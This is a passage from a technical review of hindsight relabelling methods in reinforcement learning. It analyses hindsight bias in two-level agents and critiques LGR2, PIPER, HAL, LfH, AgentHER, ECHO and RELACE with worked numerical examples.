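In one of their own examples, imitation lowered the reward by 13%. On standard goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved the median result by only 3%, but the median gain was 149% when they skewed the actions and 62% when they skewed the goals. Standard tasks may hide the problem because their goals and actions are spread fairly evenly. If the user cares about a single goal, the agent can pursue only that goal while collecting data, which removes the averaging.

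### Valid transitions that teach little

An agent that never leaves cells 0 to 2 can fill its buffer with valid relabelled transitions and still learn almost nothing about reaching cell 12. Relabelled experience helps only if the network can generalize from it to the goals people want, so the relabelled goals should resemble those goals.

When relabelling goals, Manela and Biess therefore favour achieved goals that are close to the desired ones, especially those still rare in the buffer. Their method learned faster than HER and reached higher success rates on simulated ball-throwing tasks. It does not suit tasks whose starting positions are among the desired goals, because it would then favour attempts in which nothing moved.

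A valid relabelled transition can still mislead the network trained on it. If a robot arm never touches the box it should push, the box stays where it was, and relabelling makes that position the new goal. The reward for success is correct because the box is at the new goal. But the network may then predict that leaving the box alone also works for other goals.

### What changes with two levels

The low-level policy is part of the high level's environment. The table shows how the four conditions apply to a two-level agent that relabels subgoals for its low level and final goals for its high level.

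| Condition | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| The goal does not affect the response | Holds in most tasks | Fails if the low level also takes the final goal as an input |
| The learner can compute the new reward | Holds if the reward depends only on the state reached | Fails if the reward depends on what happened during the $k$ steps and the learner did not store it |
| The method can use off-policy data | Holds for one-step updates | Holds for the choice of subgoal, but each transition also contains $k$ actions by an older low level |
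| The new goal does not favour luck | Holds in a deterministic environment | Fails if the low level acts at random or has changed |

The last row is an inference from Blier and Ollivier's theorems, which cover single-level agents. Because the low level explores with noise, the same subgoal can lead to different places even when the environment is deterministic, so the theorem that justifies HER in deterministic environments does not cover the high level.

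Suppose a robot has to cross a gap. If the high level makes the far side the subgoal, the low level gets across 32% of the time and otherwise falls in and cannot get out. Using a bridge takes one more subgoal but always works. With $k = 4$ steps per subgoal and $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, the delay reduces the value of the bridge to $0.9^4 = 0.66$, about twice the 0.32 for crossing directly. But if four-fifths of the training transitions for the direct crossing are relabelled successes, its estimated value is $0.2 \times 0.32 + 0.8 = 0.86$, and the high level chooses it over the bridge.

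As the low level improves, the estimate may become less wrong. If the success rate rises to 81%, crossing directly is better than using the bridge, and 0.86 is only slightly too high. Old failures in the buffer make the crossing look worse than it now is, while relabelling makes it look better, so the two errors partly cancel, though nothing ensures that they do so at the right time.

While the low level is still learning, the buffer mixes outcomes from different versions of it, so switching off its noise is not enough to restore the theorem's main assumption. Freezing a noiseless low level would restore it, but the low level could then no longer improve. Applying USHER to the high level could correct for the noise, but its weights rely on the assumption that the state and the choice of subgoal determine the probabilities of the next state. Those probabilities also depend on which version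 of the low level was acting, which is hidden information, much like the wind in the throwing task.

HAC moves the bias from the final goal to the subgoals. It replaces each subgoal with the state the robot reached, so relabelling the final goal can no longer favour lucky outcomes. But when the robot falls into the gap, the rewritten transition lists the bottom as its subgoal, so crossing directly appears to succeed every time. Only HAC's penalties for missed subgoals record the falls as failures.

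To test directly for hindsight bias at the high level, researchers could train two-level agents in a deterministic environment and vary only the amount of noise in the low level. They could then compare the high level's value estimates with how often its subgoals lead to the final goal.

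## Language-guided reward relabelling tested against these conditions

LGR2, which Singh and colleagues first released in June 2024, combines two of the rewrites described earlier. It replaces the high level's stored rewards with the output of a function that a language model helps to write, and relabels final goals in hindsight. Singh and colleagues argue that this stabilises high-level training because the new rewards do not depend on the changing low-level policy. That is true of the rewards, but the stored next states still depend on that policy, and the hindsight goals are places that the low level happened to reach.

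### From an instruction to a relabelled buffer

LGR2 takes its two prompts, one for describing the motion and one for coding the reward, from Yu and colleagues' Language to Rewards. The language model answers them once per task, before training, so it never slows down the learning. The result is a reward of the form

$$r_\phi(s_t, g^{\star}, g_t)$$

which scores the choice of subgoal $g_t$ in state $s_t$ when the final goal is $g^{\star}$. The state that the agent reaches $k$ steps later is not an input. Each round of training then has four steps:

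1. Both policies act, and the learner stores their transitions in two separate buffers. The low level earns 0 when it is within a small distance of its subgoal and −1 otherwise.
2. The learner samples stretches of high-level experience and puts $r_\phi(s_t, g^{\star}, g_t)$ in place of the stored reward.
3. It stores copies of the same stretches with hindsight goals $\hat{g}$ and recomputes the reward to match.
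4. It trains both levels on samples from their buffers with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also encourages a policy to keep its choices varied.

For example, in the first row of the failed corridor attempt, step 2 changes only the reward, from 0 to $r_\phi$. The next state is still cell 3.

The printed pseudocode differs from this description because it adds the rewritten transitions to the buffer without removing the originals. An agent trained this way would receive two rewards for the same choice, one of which still depends on the low level. If the buffer held equal numbers of each, half of the drift in the reward would remain. This may only be an error in the pseudocode, since the text describes the rewards as replaced.

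### What the language model contributes

The language model writes little of the reward, as the prompts and sample programs in the paper's appendix show. For the maze task, the first prompt has the model lay out walls and gates on a table and choose an object's final position, which is closer to setting up a task than to scoring behaviour. The second prompt provides functions for resetting the environment, setting the gripper's position, generating the maze and running the simulation. None of these functions has a weight or returns a reward.

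GPT-3.5's sample program for the maze sets the same three gripper positions as the example answer in the prompt. Their heights are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.64, although the gripper in this task has to stay at table height, which the prompt gives as 0.42. The samples for picking up a block and for placing one in a bin repeat these positions. Every function in these programs only prints a message, such as a notice that the simulation is running. For the kitchen task, the prompt itself gives the value for the microwave door, −0.75.

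Singh and colleagues write that their samples include both failures and successes, but they do not mark which are which, so the programs used in the experiments may have been better than these samples. Even so, a program built from these functions could only supply target positions. People would still have to decide how to measure the distance to a target and how much reward to give for it. "Choosing targets" would be a more accurate term for what the program does than "reward generation".

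It is also unclear how LGR2 uses the targets during training. The language model runs only once per task, but each attempt has a randomly generated final goal. A position fixed before training cannot match all of these goals, so $r_\phi$ has to take the goal from the transition. But given the final goal and the subgoal as coordinates, a person could write a reward for the distance between them in one line.

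### Four simulated tasks and one real arm

Singh and colleagues tested LGR2 on four simulated tasks with sparse rewards, using five random seeds:

- moving a closed gripper through a randomly generated maze of four rooms;
- picking up a block and carrying it to a goal above the table;
- placing a block in a bin;
- opening a microwave door in a simulated kitchen.

The subgoals are waypoints in the maze, but in more complex tasks such as the kitchen they are complete states of the robot and its surroundings. This gives the high-level policy many more ways to set an impossible subgoal.

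There were six main baselines:

| Baseline | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L2R | Trains a single-level SAC agent on the language-derived reward | Some progress in the maze, failure on the harder tasks |
| SAGA | Trains a second network to keep subgoals in line with the current low level | Strong in the maze, much weaker elsewhere |
| RAPS | Has the high level choose from ready-made movements | Good in the maze, poor elsewhere |
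| HAC | Replaces missed subgoals with the states reached | Below LGR2 |
| HIER | Trains two SAC levels on the task's own reward | Far below LGR2 |
| DAC | Trains a single-level agent with one demonstration | No significant progress |

L2R here trains a policy, whereas the original Language to Rewards used a planner. The comparison therefore shows that a single-level learner does badly with this reward, but it doesn't show how well the original planner would have done.

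Singh and colleagues present the results as learning curves, without a table of final success rates, and their summary figures are hard to reconcile. In the fifth version of the paper, they give LGR2's success rate as "over 55%" in one place and as "55% higher" than that of the baselines in another. Both figures can describe the same result if "higher" means percentage points and the best baseline almost never succeeds, but in the maze two of the baselines did well. Another version of the paper gives success rates above 70%.

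On harder tasks, such as the block-lifting and kitchen tasks, the low level also learned to imitate a single demonstration, while the maze agents had none. Singh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LGR2 works without extensive labelled data or demonstrations. One demonstration is not extensive, but when rewards are sparse it can determine whether the low level ever grasps the block.

The most informative comparison is with HIER-HER, a two-level agent that uses hindsight goals but gets its high-level reward from the environment. Singh and colleagues say it keeps every other part of LGR2, which should include the demonstration. LGR2 learned faster and succeeded more often on all four tasks, so changing the reward helped. The experiment does not show that the language model was responsible, because no agent was trained on a hand-written reward with the same three inputs. It also does not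 rule out a simpler explanation than stability, which is that $r_\phi$ can reward a sensible subgoal even when the low level fails to reach it.

Removing hindsight goals from LGR2 hurt performance on every task. Singh and colleagues explain that the language-guided rewards are too sparse to be useful alone. Elsewhere they credit the same rewards with giving dense feedback, because LGR2 collected more reward per attempt than HAC or HIER. If that measure uses each method's own reward, it is weak evidence of learning, because adding 1 to every reward would raise it without changing what the agent does.

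They then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm, with a depth camera tracking the arm, the block and the bin. In five sets of ten trials per task, LGR2 succeeded 60% of the time on the pick-and-place task and 50% of the time on the bin task. L2R, the best baseline there, made no significant progress. The reported variances are 0.07 for pick-and-place and 0.03 for the bin. If these are variances between sets, the bin result varied about as much as chance would predict, since ten trials at a 50% success rate give a variance of 0.025. The pick-and-place result varied nearly three times as much as chance would predict, so some other factor may have differed between sets, such as the camera's accuracy or the block's position.

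### A steady reward with drifting next states

The corridor makes it possible to check the claim of stability. What follows is an analysis of the formula, not a result from the experiments. Suppose first that $r_\phi$ scores a subgoal by how close it is to the final goal:

$$r_\phi = 1 - \frac{|g^{\star} - g_t|}{12}$$

When cell 12 is the final goal, the high level earns 1 for naming cell 12 as the subgoal, whether the agent ends in cell 3, reaches cell 12 or never moves. Naming the sensible subgoals 4, 8 and 12 in sequence earns 0.33 + 0.67 + 1 = 2, while naming 12 three times earns 3. The high level would learn to pass the final goal straight to the low level, which then has to solve the whole task alone. The state the agent reaches next doesn't change this incentive, because naming 12 is worth the same from every cell.

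For the next state to matter, the reward has to depend on the agent's current position as well. Suppose instead that $r_\phi$ is 1 when the high level names the final goal from at most four cells away, and 0 otherwise. Naming cell 8 from cell 4 now earns nothing immediately, but it is useful because the agent can earn 1 from cell 8. The learner discovers this through the value of the next state:

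$$Q(s_t, g^{\star}, g_t) = r_\phi(s_t, g^{\star}, g_t) + \gamma_H\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{g'} Q(s_{t+k}, g^{\star}, g')\right]$$

Here $\gamma_H$ is the high level's discount per choice. The expectation depends on where the low level goes, so it changes as the low level learns. The table compares the two rewards without discounting as the low level's chance of a correct step rises from 0.75 to 0.95. The high level selects cells 4, 8 and 12 in turn.

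| Choice | Value with the task's own reward | Value with the fixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 8, subgoal 12 | 0.32, then 0.81 | 1, then 1 |
| Cell 4, subgoal 8 | 0.10, then 0.66 | 0.32, then 0.81 |
| Cell 0, subgoal 4 | 0.03, then 0.54 | 0.10, then 0.66 |

The fixed reward removes the drift only for the last choice, and it does so by giving full reward to a move that at first fails two times out of three. For the two earlier choices, the values change by about 0.5 or more under either reward, and at cell 0 the change is slightly larger with the fixed one. If half the buffer came from each period, the estimated value of naming cell 8 from cell 4 would be 0.57, the same error that the task's own reward produced one choice later.

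In their section on limitations, Singh and colleagues describe LGR2 as a remedy for non-stationarity in the reward and leave changes in the transitions to future work. Such changes can affect training under their settings, because the replay buffer holds ten million transitions and training in the maze lasts only 380,000 steps. Unless relabelling makes dozens of copies of every transition, the earliest and least accurate next states stay in the buffer until training ends.

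Their experimental evidence for stability is the average distance between each subgoal and the state the low level reached, which was lower for LGR2 than for HIER at the start, middle and end of training. This shows that LGR2's subgoals were easier to reach. But the distance would be zero if the high level always chose the agent's current position as the subgoal and the low level stayed put.

A falling distance can be a sign of drift. As the corridor's low level improves, its average distance from subgoal 4 after four steps falls from 1 cell to 0.2, while the distribution of next states changes by a total variation distance of 0.50. Easy subgoals reduce drift, since even the early low level gets from cell 0 to cell 1 within four steps more than 99% of the time. If LGR2's subgoals were easy from the start, its transitions may have drifted less than HIER's. Researchers could check this by running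 the current low level on old states and subgoals from the buffer and comparing the resulting next states with the stored ones.

### What the hindsight goals bring back

LGR2 meets two of the four conditions for valid relabelling better than most two-level agents do. Its low-level policy takes the state and the subgoal but not the final goal, so changing the final goal does not change how the low level would have acted. The learner can also always compute the new reward, because $r_\phi$ depends only on the state, the goal and the subgoal, not on the steps in between.

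But the new goals come from the low level's behaviour. In the failed attempt, the agent ended in cell 7, so hindsight relabelling can make cell 7 the final goal. With the first version of $r_\phi$, the stored reward for naming cell 12 from cell 5 then becomes $1 - \frac{5}{12} = 0.58$. A perfect low level given the same starting cells and subgoals would have ended the last stretch in cell 9, and with 9 as the new goal the reward would have been 0.75. The low level therefore affects the stored rewards again, even though it is not an input to $r_\phi$.

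This leaves each reward correct for its own goal, which the learner receives as input, but it changes how often the high level trains on each goal. If the low level seldom gets past cell 7 early in training, it supplies few transitions with goals beyond that cell, so the high level learns mostly about short trips.

The more serious problem is hindsight bias, which can enter through the next state even when the reward ignores the outcome. Suppose each attempt has two choices, subgoals 4 and 8, and is relabelled with the cell where it ended. Any attempt that ends in cell 8 after eight steps must have been in cell 4 after the first four. The early low level therefore reaches cell 4 on time in every attempt relabelled with goal 8, compared with 32% of all attempts.

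The second version of $r_\phi$ gives cell 4 a reward of 1 for goal 8, because the goal is four cells away, and gives cell 3 a reward of 0. Training on the relabelled transitions alone would set the value of the first choice to 1 instead of 0.32. Such lucky stretches are common in LGR2 because the agent takes a random action 20% of the time during training. LGR2 also fails the condition on off-policy data, as do other two-level agents that keep old next states.

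### PIPER: a reward learned from what the low level achieved

A reward for the high level can also take account of outcomes. Singh, Suttle and colleagues (2024), in *PIPER*, fit a reward model to comparisons between stretches of high-level behaviour, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and then overwrite the stored high-level rewards with its output. No language model is involved. Because people could not make enough comparisons, a program makes them, using where the agent was at the end of each subgoal:

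$$r^s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent ended close to } g^{\star} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The stretch with the higher total wins, and equal totals count as half a win each. Early in training, almost every comparison is a tie because neither stretch gets near the goal. PIPER therefore uses hindsight, picking a new goal from the states in the two stretches and comparing them again for that goal. In the corridor, a stretch that ends in cell 7 and one that ends in cell 5 tie for goal 12, but the first wins for goal 7 if the second never stopped there.

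PIPER also discourages unreachable subgoals by using the low level's value function to favour those the current low level can achieve. SayCan's feasibility estimates serve a similar purpose. LGR2's reward has no such term, which matters because it cannot learn from the outcome that a subgoal was out of reach.

Singh and colleagues write that PIPER's relabelling eliminates the usual non-stationarity because the learned reward does not depend on the changing low level. The low level is not an input to the reward model, but its successes and failures determine the comparisons from which the model learns. Suppose two stretches in the corridor match until the agent is in cell 8 with four steps left. In one, the high level sets cell 12 as the subgoal, while in the other it sets cell 8, so the agent stays there and fails.

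With the early low level, the first stretch wins 32% of the comparisons and ties the other 68%. Counting each tie as half a win gives it 66% of the wins, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a reward gap of $\ln(0.66/0.34) \approx 0.66$ between naming 12 and naming 8. With the later low level, the first stretch gets 91% of the wins and the gap grows to about 2.3. The reward for the same choice in the same state therefore changes as the low level improves. PIPER's pseudocode keeps old comparisons alongside new ones, so the reward is fitted to comparisons from a mixture of earlier and later low levels.

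PIPER includes a measure against this movement in the reward. The high level trains on rewards from a second copy of the model, whose parameters $\phi'$ follow those of the first only gradually:

$$\phi' \leftarrow \tau\phi + (1 - \tau)\phi'$$

Singh and colleagues say they introduce this copy because the learned reward model is non-stationary. The slow update smooths the changes but does not remove them, and it leaves the next states in the buffer unchanged.

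The printed method also leaves the final goal out of the reward model, written as $\hat{r}_\phi(s_t, g_t)$, and out of the stored comparisons, which taken literally would make some comparisons conflict. A stretch that reaches cell 12 should be preferred to one that ends in cell 7 when the final goal is 12, but the preference should reverse when the final goal is 7. A reward model without the final goal as an input would have to average the two preferences. The state may include the final goal in the actual code, as it would have to for the hindsight comparisons to make sense. LGR2's formula avoids the ambiguity by including the final goal as an input.

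LGR2's reward does not drift, but it does not reflect whether a subgoal failed. PIPER's reward does reflect this, but it changes whenever the low-level policy changes. Neither system updates the next states. In later work, Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train the high-level policy directly on comparisons between sequences of subgoals. Their paper, *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, still describes non-stationarity and unreachable subgoals as the two fundamental problems of hierarchical learning.

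PIPER succeeded in more than 50% of attempts in sparse-reward simulated tasks where most baselines made no significant progress. Its test tasks included a maze, picking and placing, and a kitchen, all of which LGR2's experiments also cover. LGR2's baselines did not include PIPER, though that comparison would have been especially useful because both systems overwrite high-level rewards and use hindsight goals, but only LGR2 needs a language model.

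## Relabelling failed attempts in words

LGR2 and PIPER relabel with goals that a program can read from the state, such as the position of a block. When the goal is a sentence, the method has to determine which sentence a failed attempt satisfied. If a robot told to put a cup in the sink leaves it beside the sink, the result satisfies "move the cup", "put the cup next to the sink" and "keep the sink empty", but the robot would learn nothing about cups from the last one. Relabelling in words therefore requires both writing a sentence and checking that the attempt satisfies it.

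### Who supplies the sentence

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) uses a program for both steps. Its two-level agent, HAL, pushes coloured objects in a simulator. The high-level policy picks an instruction about how two objects should lie relative to each other, and the low-level policy follows it for five steps. After every push, the program lists the instructions that have just become true. The learner stores the push again under each of them, with a reward of 1. It also stores the push under instructions that came true later, with a reward discounted for the delay, although Jiang and colleagues note that this is not usually the true discounted reward.

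The low-level policy learned from 600 instructions in more than 10,000 phrasings, and did much worse when trained without relabelling. When training left out every instruction with "red" in its first half, it still completed about 8 of the omitted instructions per attempt, compared with 20 of the ones it had trained on.

HAL's high-level policy learns only from the task's own reward, without relabelled transitions. It starts training after the low level has finished training, so its old transitions stay valid. Choosing from 80 instructions, it solved all three arrangement tasks in the main test, while a single-level agent solved two and HIRO solved none.

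HAL's program has access to the position of every object, which would not be available in a real kitchen. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, replaced the program with Flamingo, a vision-language model. They told an agent in a simulated house about 10,000 times to lift any object, then showed Flamingo the last image of each attempt and asked what the object was. The answer became the new instruction ("Lift a plane"), and the agent learned by imitating its relabelled attempts. Its success at lifting a named object rose from 7.1% to 64.4%, while perfect labels would have brought it to 97.9%. In a second experiment, Flamingo labelled the same attempts once by the object's name and once by its colour, which produced two training sets without new attempts.

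Only 54.7% of Flamingo's labels contained the right name. Adding 32 worked examples to the prompt raised this to 77.2%, but the agent's success rate fell to 52.9%. When Flamingo was uncertain, the examples led it to name another object in the room. Its mistakes without them were mostly words that no instruction used, and these did little harm. Discarding the half of the labels with the lowest confidence raised the success rate to 78.6%, so an automatic labeller should be able to leave an attempt unlabelled.

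*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's labels for reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Its method, OIR, is tested in Craftax, a game much like Minecraft. A program turns each attempt into text, and the language model infers which instruction the agent was following. OIR uses ELLM's similarity score to check whether the agent followed an instruction, but it names goals after the agent acts, whereas ELLM suggests them beforehand. The new instructions go into a buffer from which later attempts draw their goals, with priority for those the agent completes some of the time.

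OIR beat the comparison methods on nearly every instruction, over three runs. But similarity is a weak test of success, since "place a table" and "stand near a table" may have similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the language model can mislabel long attempts, so they add instructions from hand-written rules.

### Naming one attempt and scoring the whole group

The most developed of these methods trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Such a model usually learns from demonstrations first and then from its own attempts. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, start from GRPO, the method that compares whole attempts at the same task. GRPO makes a group of attempts, here eight, and gives attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ the advantage

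$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

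Learning from Hindsight (LfH) gives such groups a second use. Suppose a robot is told to put a green container in a bowl but keeps picking up a roll of tape.

1. If a group's average reward is below 0.8, LfH picks one of its failed attempts at random.
2. A vision-language model watches the video of this attempt, with a list of the objects in the scene. If the gripper never touched anything, the model answers "Nothing" and LfH drops the group. Otherwise it writes a short instruction for what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl".
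3. In separate queries, the model judges whether each of the eight attempts completed the new instruction. "Yes" earns 1, "no" earns 0 and "unsure" earns 0.5.
4. GRPO computes advantages from these scores and trains the policy on the group under the new instruction, alongside its normal training on the original one.

All eight attempts need the same new instruction because GRPO compares them with one another. An attempt at moving tape can't be scored on the same scale as an attempt at opening a drawer.

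Scoring the whole group also limits hindsight bias. In the earlier example, each jump lands on a random one of ten cells. If a learner relabels each of eight jumps with the cell where it landed, all eight count as successes. If it instead scores all eight against the cell where one of them landed, the expected share of successes is $(1 + 7 \times 0.1)/8 \approx 0.21$. That is still about twice the true rate, because the jump that supplied the goal always succeeds. Leaving that jump out would lower the expected share to 0.1. Xu and colleagues do not measure this bias.

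The score for "unsure" does not always have the cautious effect it seems to have. If six attempts fail and two are unsure, the two get an advantage of 1.73, exactly what two clear successes would get. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference between 0.5 and 1. An unsure attempt counts for less than a success only when the group also contains a success. (LfH discards groups with a very low average score, which may remove some of these cases.)

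### Why a biased correction works better

The robot chose its actions while following the original instruction $g$, and LfH trains on them under the new instruction $g'$. Instead of the exact correction from hindsight policy gradients, a product of probability ratios over all the steps so far, LfH uses the ratio for the current step alone:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t, g)}$$

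Here $o_t$ is what the robot sees, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that made the attempt and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training.

In the robot's attempts, the median of this ratio was 0.94, so a typical action was almost as likely under the new instruction as under the old one. But multiplying the ratios across steps compounds small differences. Fifty ratios of 0.94 have a product of 0.045, and some steps have far lower ratios. The median of the exact product was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$. The computer rounded 16.6% of the products to zero, while the largest tenth carried 68.7% of the total weight. Training with these weights therefore relies on a few attempts and ignores almost all the others. In the experiments, both the exact correction and a version that rescales the weights did worse than GRPO without relabelling.

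The per-step ratio accounts for the action but not for how the robot came to be where it was. A robot told to move the tape might never have reached towards the container first, yet LfH trains on those moments as if they were normal for the new instruction. The resulting bias is small when the two instructions lead to similar behaviour, and an instruction that describes a failed attempt at the original task often will. LfH also limits the damage from bad labels by capping the new term:

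$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \min(L_{\text{hindsight}},\, c)$$

Xu and colleagues set the cap $c$ so that it affected about the top 15% of values early in training, and chose $\lambda$ to give the two terms roughly equal weight.

### Five times fewer attempts

The main tests used LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks in which the robot must do something its demonstrations did not show, in familiar scenes. LfH reached GRPO's final level after 6 training steps, while GRPO needed about 30. Each step took 64 attempts in three of the four task groups, so LfH needed 384 attempts there and GRPO about 1,920. LfH could learn from 70–80% of its groups of attempts, and GRPO from 20–40%. GRPO with a learned reward for progress on the original instruction also did worse than LfH. Such a reward gives little signal when the robot moves the wrong object.

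Relabelling reduces the robot time needed, but not necessarily the computation. The vision-language model took about 155 seconds per training step on eight dedicated H100 processors. A much smaller version of the model kept most of the benefit.

For relabelling to help, the new instructions have to match the robot's behaviour, as a microwave task shows most clearly. The robot could not close the microwave door at first, and its success rate never rose above 0% with GRPO. LfH relabelled the failed attempts as putting a mug inside the microwave or pulling the door open, and success eventually rose to 94%. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups but kept the attempts, scores and advantages the same, success fell to 0%. Variation in the rewards was therefore not enough. This test covered a single task, but other checks on LIBERO-PRO agree with it. Random rewards, paraphrasing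 the original instruction and letting the model rescore attempts at it all helped very little.

Learning slowed when Xu and colleagues removed the option to answer "Nothing", the option to answer "unsure" or the list of objects from the prompts. Even with all three, the labels can be wrong. In one printed example, the model described a robot as pouring a bottle of wine into a bowl, which Xu and colleagues present as a reminder that the model can invent things.

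A real robot arm had to put the green container in the bowl, which it never managed after learning from demonstrations. After 160 training attempts, LfH succeeded 56% of the time and GRPO 22%. If these rates come from the 32 evaluation attempts listed in the settings, they would correspond to 18 and 7 successes, and a gap that large is unlikely to come from luck in the evaluation. But each method was trained only once, so the result does not show how much the success rate varies between training runs.

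Xu and colleagues also tried imitating the relabelled attempts instead of using them for reinforcement learning. After 20 steps on one group of tasks, imitation reached 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH.

### Labels that two judges accept

Imitation of relabelled attempts has worked better for agents that use websites and software tools. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) starts from failed attempts, which most training pipelines throw away. A language model sorts the failures and discards those with serious errors, such as invented observations. For each remaining attempt, it lists what the agent achieved and then writes a request that the attempt would have fulfilled, leaving the attempt itself unchanged.

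Ding calls a new request $\hat{g}$ a valid hindsight goal for an attempt if it meets two conditions:

- the agent's observations support every factual claim that the request implies;
- two independent judges each have a confidence of at least $\theta$ that the attempt is a successful demonstration of the request.

The best value of $\theta$ was 0.5. GPT-4o mini writes the request and is also the first judge, so only the second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is a different model from the writer. If no request passes both judges in three tries, AgentHER can keep one that only the first judge accepted, at 80% of the usual threshold, even though it does not meet the definition.

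Three people checked samples of the requests that AgentHER accepted for WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. They found that 94.1% of 169 requests were valid when AgentHER used one judge, and 97.1% of 137 when it used two. That is 10 mistakes and 4 mistakes, so the difference could be due to chance. Adding the second judge also reduced the share of failed attempts that AgentHER accepted from 78.0% to 71.5%. More than a third of the requests that the confidence filter rejected were valid.

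One of the printed examples shows how a wrong label can pass both judges. A user wanted a list of open issues in a software project that nobody had updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, 8 of them recently updated, but overlooked the other three and reported 8 open issues and no old ones. AgentHER relabelled the attempt with a request to list all open issues, and both judges accepted the new label because the agent had seen all 11. But the agent's final summary mentions only 8, so a model that imitates the attempt learns to give an incomplete answer.

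Training uses the accepted pairs in two ways. The model learns to imitate the attempt as a response to the new request. Direct preference optimisation also trains it to favour the attempt as a response to the new request over the same attempt as a response to the original one. This preference training may discourage useful steps. Listing the open issues was the right way to begin on the original request too, but the training makes the whole attempt less likely there, including that first step.

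Compared with training on successful attempts only, AgentHER raised success rates by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on WebArena and 7.6 to 11.4 points on ToolBench, which tests the use of online tools. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.7 points on WebArena, or 6.2 without the preference training. The trained models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, are much weaker than current ones, so the gains are more informative than the success rates themselves.

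Correct labels explain only part of that gain. When Ding assigned requests to the failed attempts at random, the model still did 2.6 points better than one trained on successes alone. In LfH's microwave task, however, mismatched instructions removed all of the benefit. A web agent may learn something from any coherent attempt, such as how to search and filter, whatever request it is paired with.

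### What AgentHER's validity argument leaves out

Ding supports the method with the proposition that, if a judge accepts exactly the valid demonstrations, an ideal policy could have produced every accepted pair of request and attempt. Ding describes this as an argument for plausibility, not a guarantee, but it still claims too much. An agent that wanders from cell 3 to cell 5, back to cell 4 and on to cell 7 has validly demonstrated how to reach cell 7, but an ideal policy would never take that route.

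A perfect judge would also accept lucky successes, such as an attempt in which the agent guessed a discount code. It evaluates one attempt at a time, so it has no information about how often the same actions would have failed. LfH at least scores seven other attempts at the same request.

The argument shows that the pairs are correct, but not that imitating them improves the policy. AgentHER does not correct for the averaging over goals that Eysenbach and colleagues found harmful.

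For imperfect judges, Ding gives a lower bound on the gain:

$$p\,\Delta - (1 - p)\,\varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the share of accepted requests that are valid, $\Delta$ is the gain with a perfect judge and $\varepsilon$ is the harm from an invalid one. With $p = 0.971$, the bound is positive as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than about 33 times $\Delta$. But this assumes that $\Delta$ is positive, which is what the experiments have to show, and that the judges' mistakes are independent of each other. Two judges that both overlook wrong final answers will make the same mistake on every attempt of that kind. The evidence that AgentHER works is therefore its test results, which come from tasks that Ding kept out of the training data.

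### Rewriting the steps, or only the credit

A language model can also rewrite the record of what the agent did. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) describes ECHO, a method in which GPT-4o reads an attempt, lists goals that it now knows how to reach, and writes a short plan for each. In one case, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. HER could not use the star as a goal because the agent never picked it up, but ECHO wrote a plan for fetching it.

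ECHO keeps the shortest plan for each goal in a memory that the agent reads before its next task. It doesn't train a network. On a grid with four rooms, ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of the same agent without a memory. On a second test, where the agent asked simulated colleagues for information, ECHO needed fewer messages than the basic agent but was less accurate than a simpler method that stores written reflections.

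A plan that nobody has carried out is a prediction, not a record of the environment's behaviour, so the conditions for valid relabelling do not apply to it. The natural way to check it is to carry it out. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of its rewritten plans, and it reached the goal with 34 of them. Of the six failures, two came from impossible steps and four from the agent not following the plan. For comparison, Ding turned ECHO's plans into training data, and this worked less well than AgentHER, which does not change the steps.

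Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, leave both the goal and the steps unchanged and use hindsight only to divide up the credit. After an attempt, the language model that acted scores each of its actions twice: once in the original context, and once with the final outcome in the prompt as the target. If $u_t$ is the second score divided by the first and $\bar{u}$ is its average over the attempt, the action's share of the final reward $R$ becomes

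$$Q_t = w_t\, \gamma^{T-t} R, \qquad w_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{u_t}{\bar{u}},\ 0.8,\ 1.2\right)$$

where $T$ is the last step and "clip" keeps the weight between 0.8 and 1.2. An action that makes more sense once the outcome is known gets up to 20% more credit. RELACE then compares these values between actions that different attempts took in similar states.

If the attempt failed and $R$ is 0, every $Q_t$ is 0 whatever the weights are. RELACE can therefore make a successful attempt more informative, but unlike relabelling, it cannot turn a failed attempt into a successful one. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, RELACE succeeded 96.4% of the time on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop, compared with 90.9% and 73.8% for GiGPO. Besides the weights, the methods differed in their discount factors, which were 0.6 for RELACE and 0.95 for GiGPO, so a reward ten steps away keeps 0.6% of its value in RELACE and 60% in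 GiGPO. HiPER had reached 95.3% on ALFWorld with the same language model, but GiGPO scored four points lower in HiPER's experiments than in RELACE's, so the HiPER and RELACE results are not directly comparable.

### What a high-level policy would need

HAL is the only one of these systems with two levels, and it relabels only the lower one.

| System | What hindsight changes | How the agent learns | Levels |
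|---|---|---|---|
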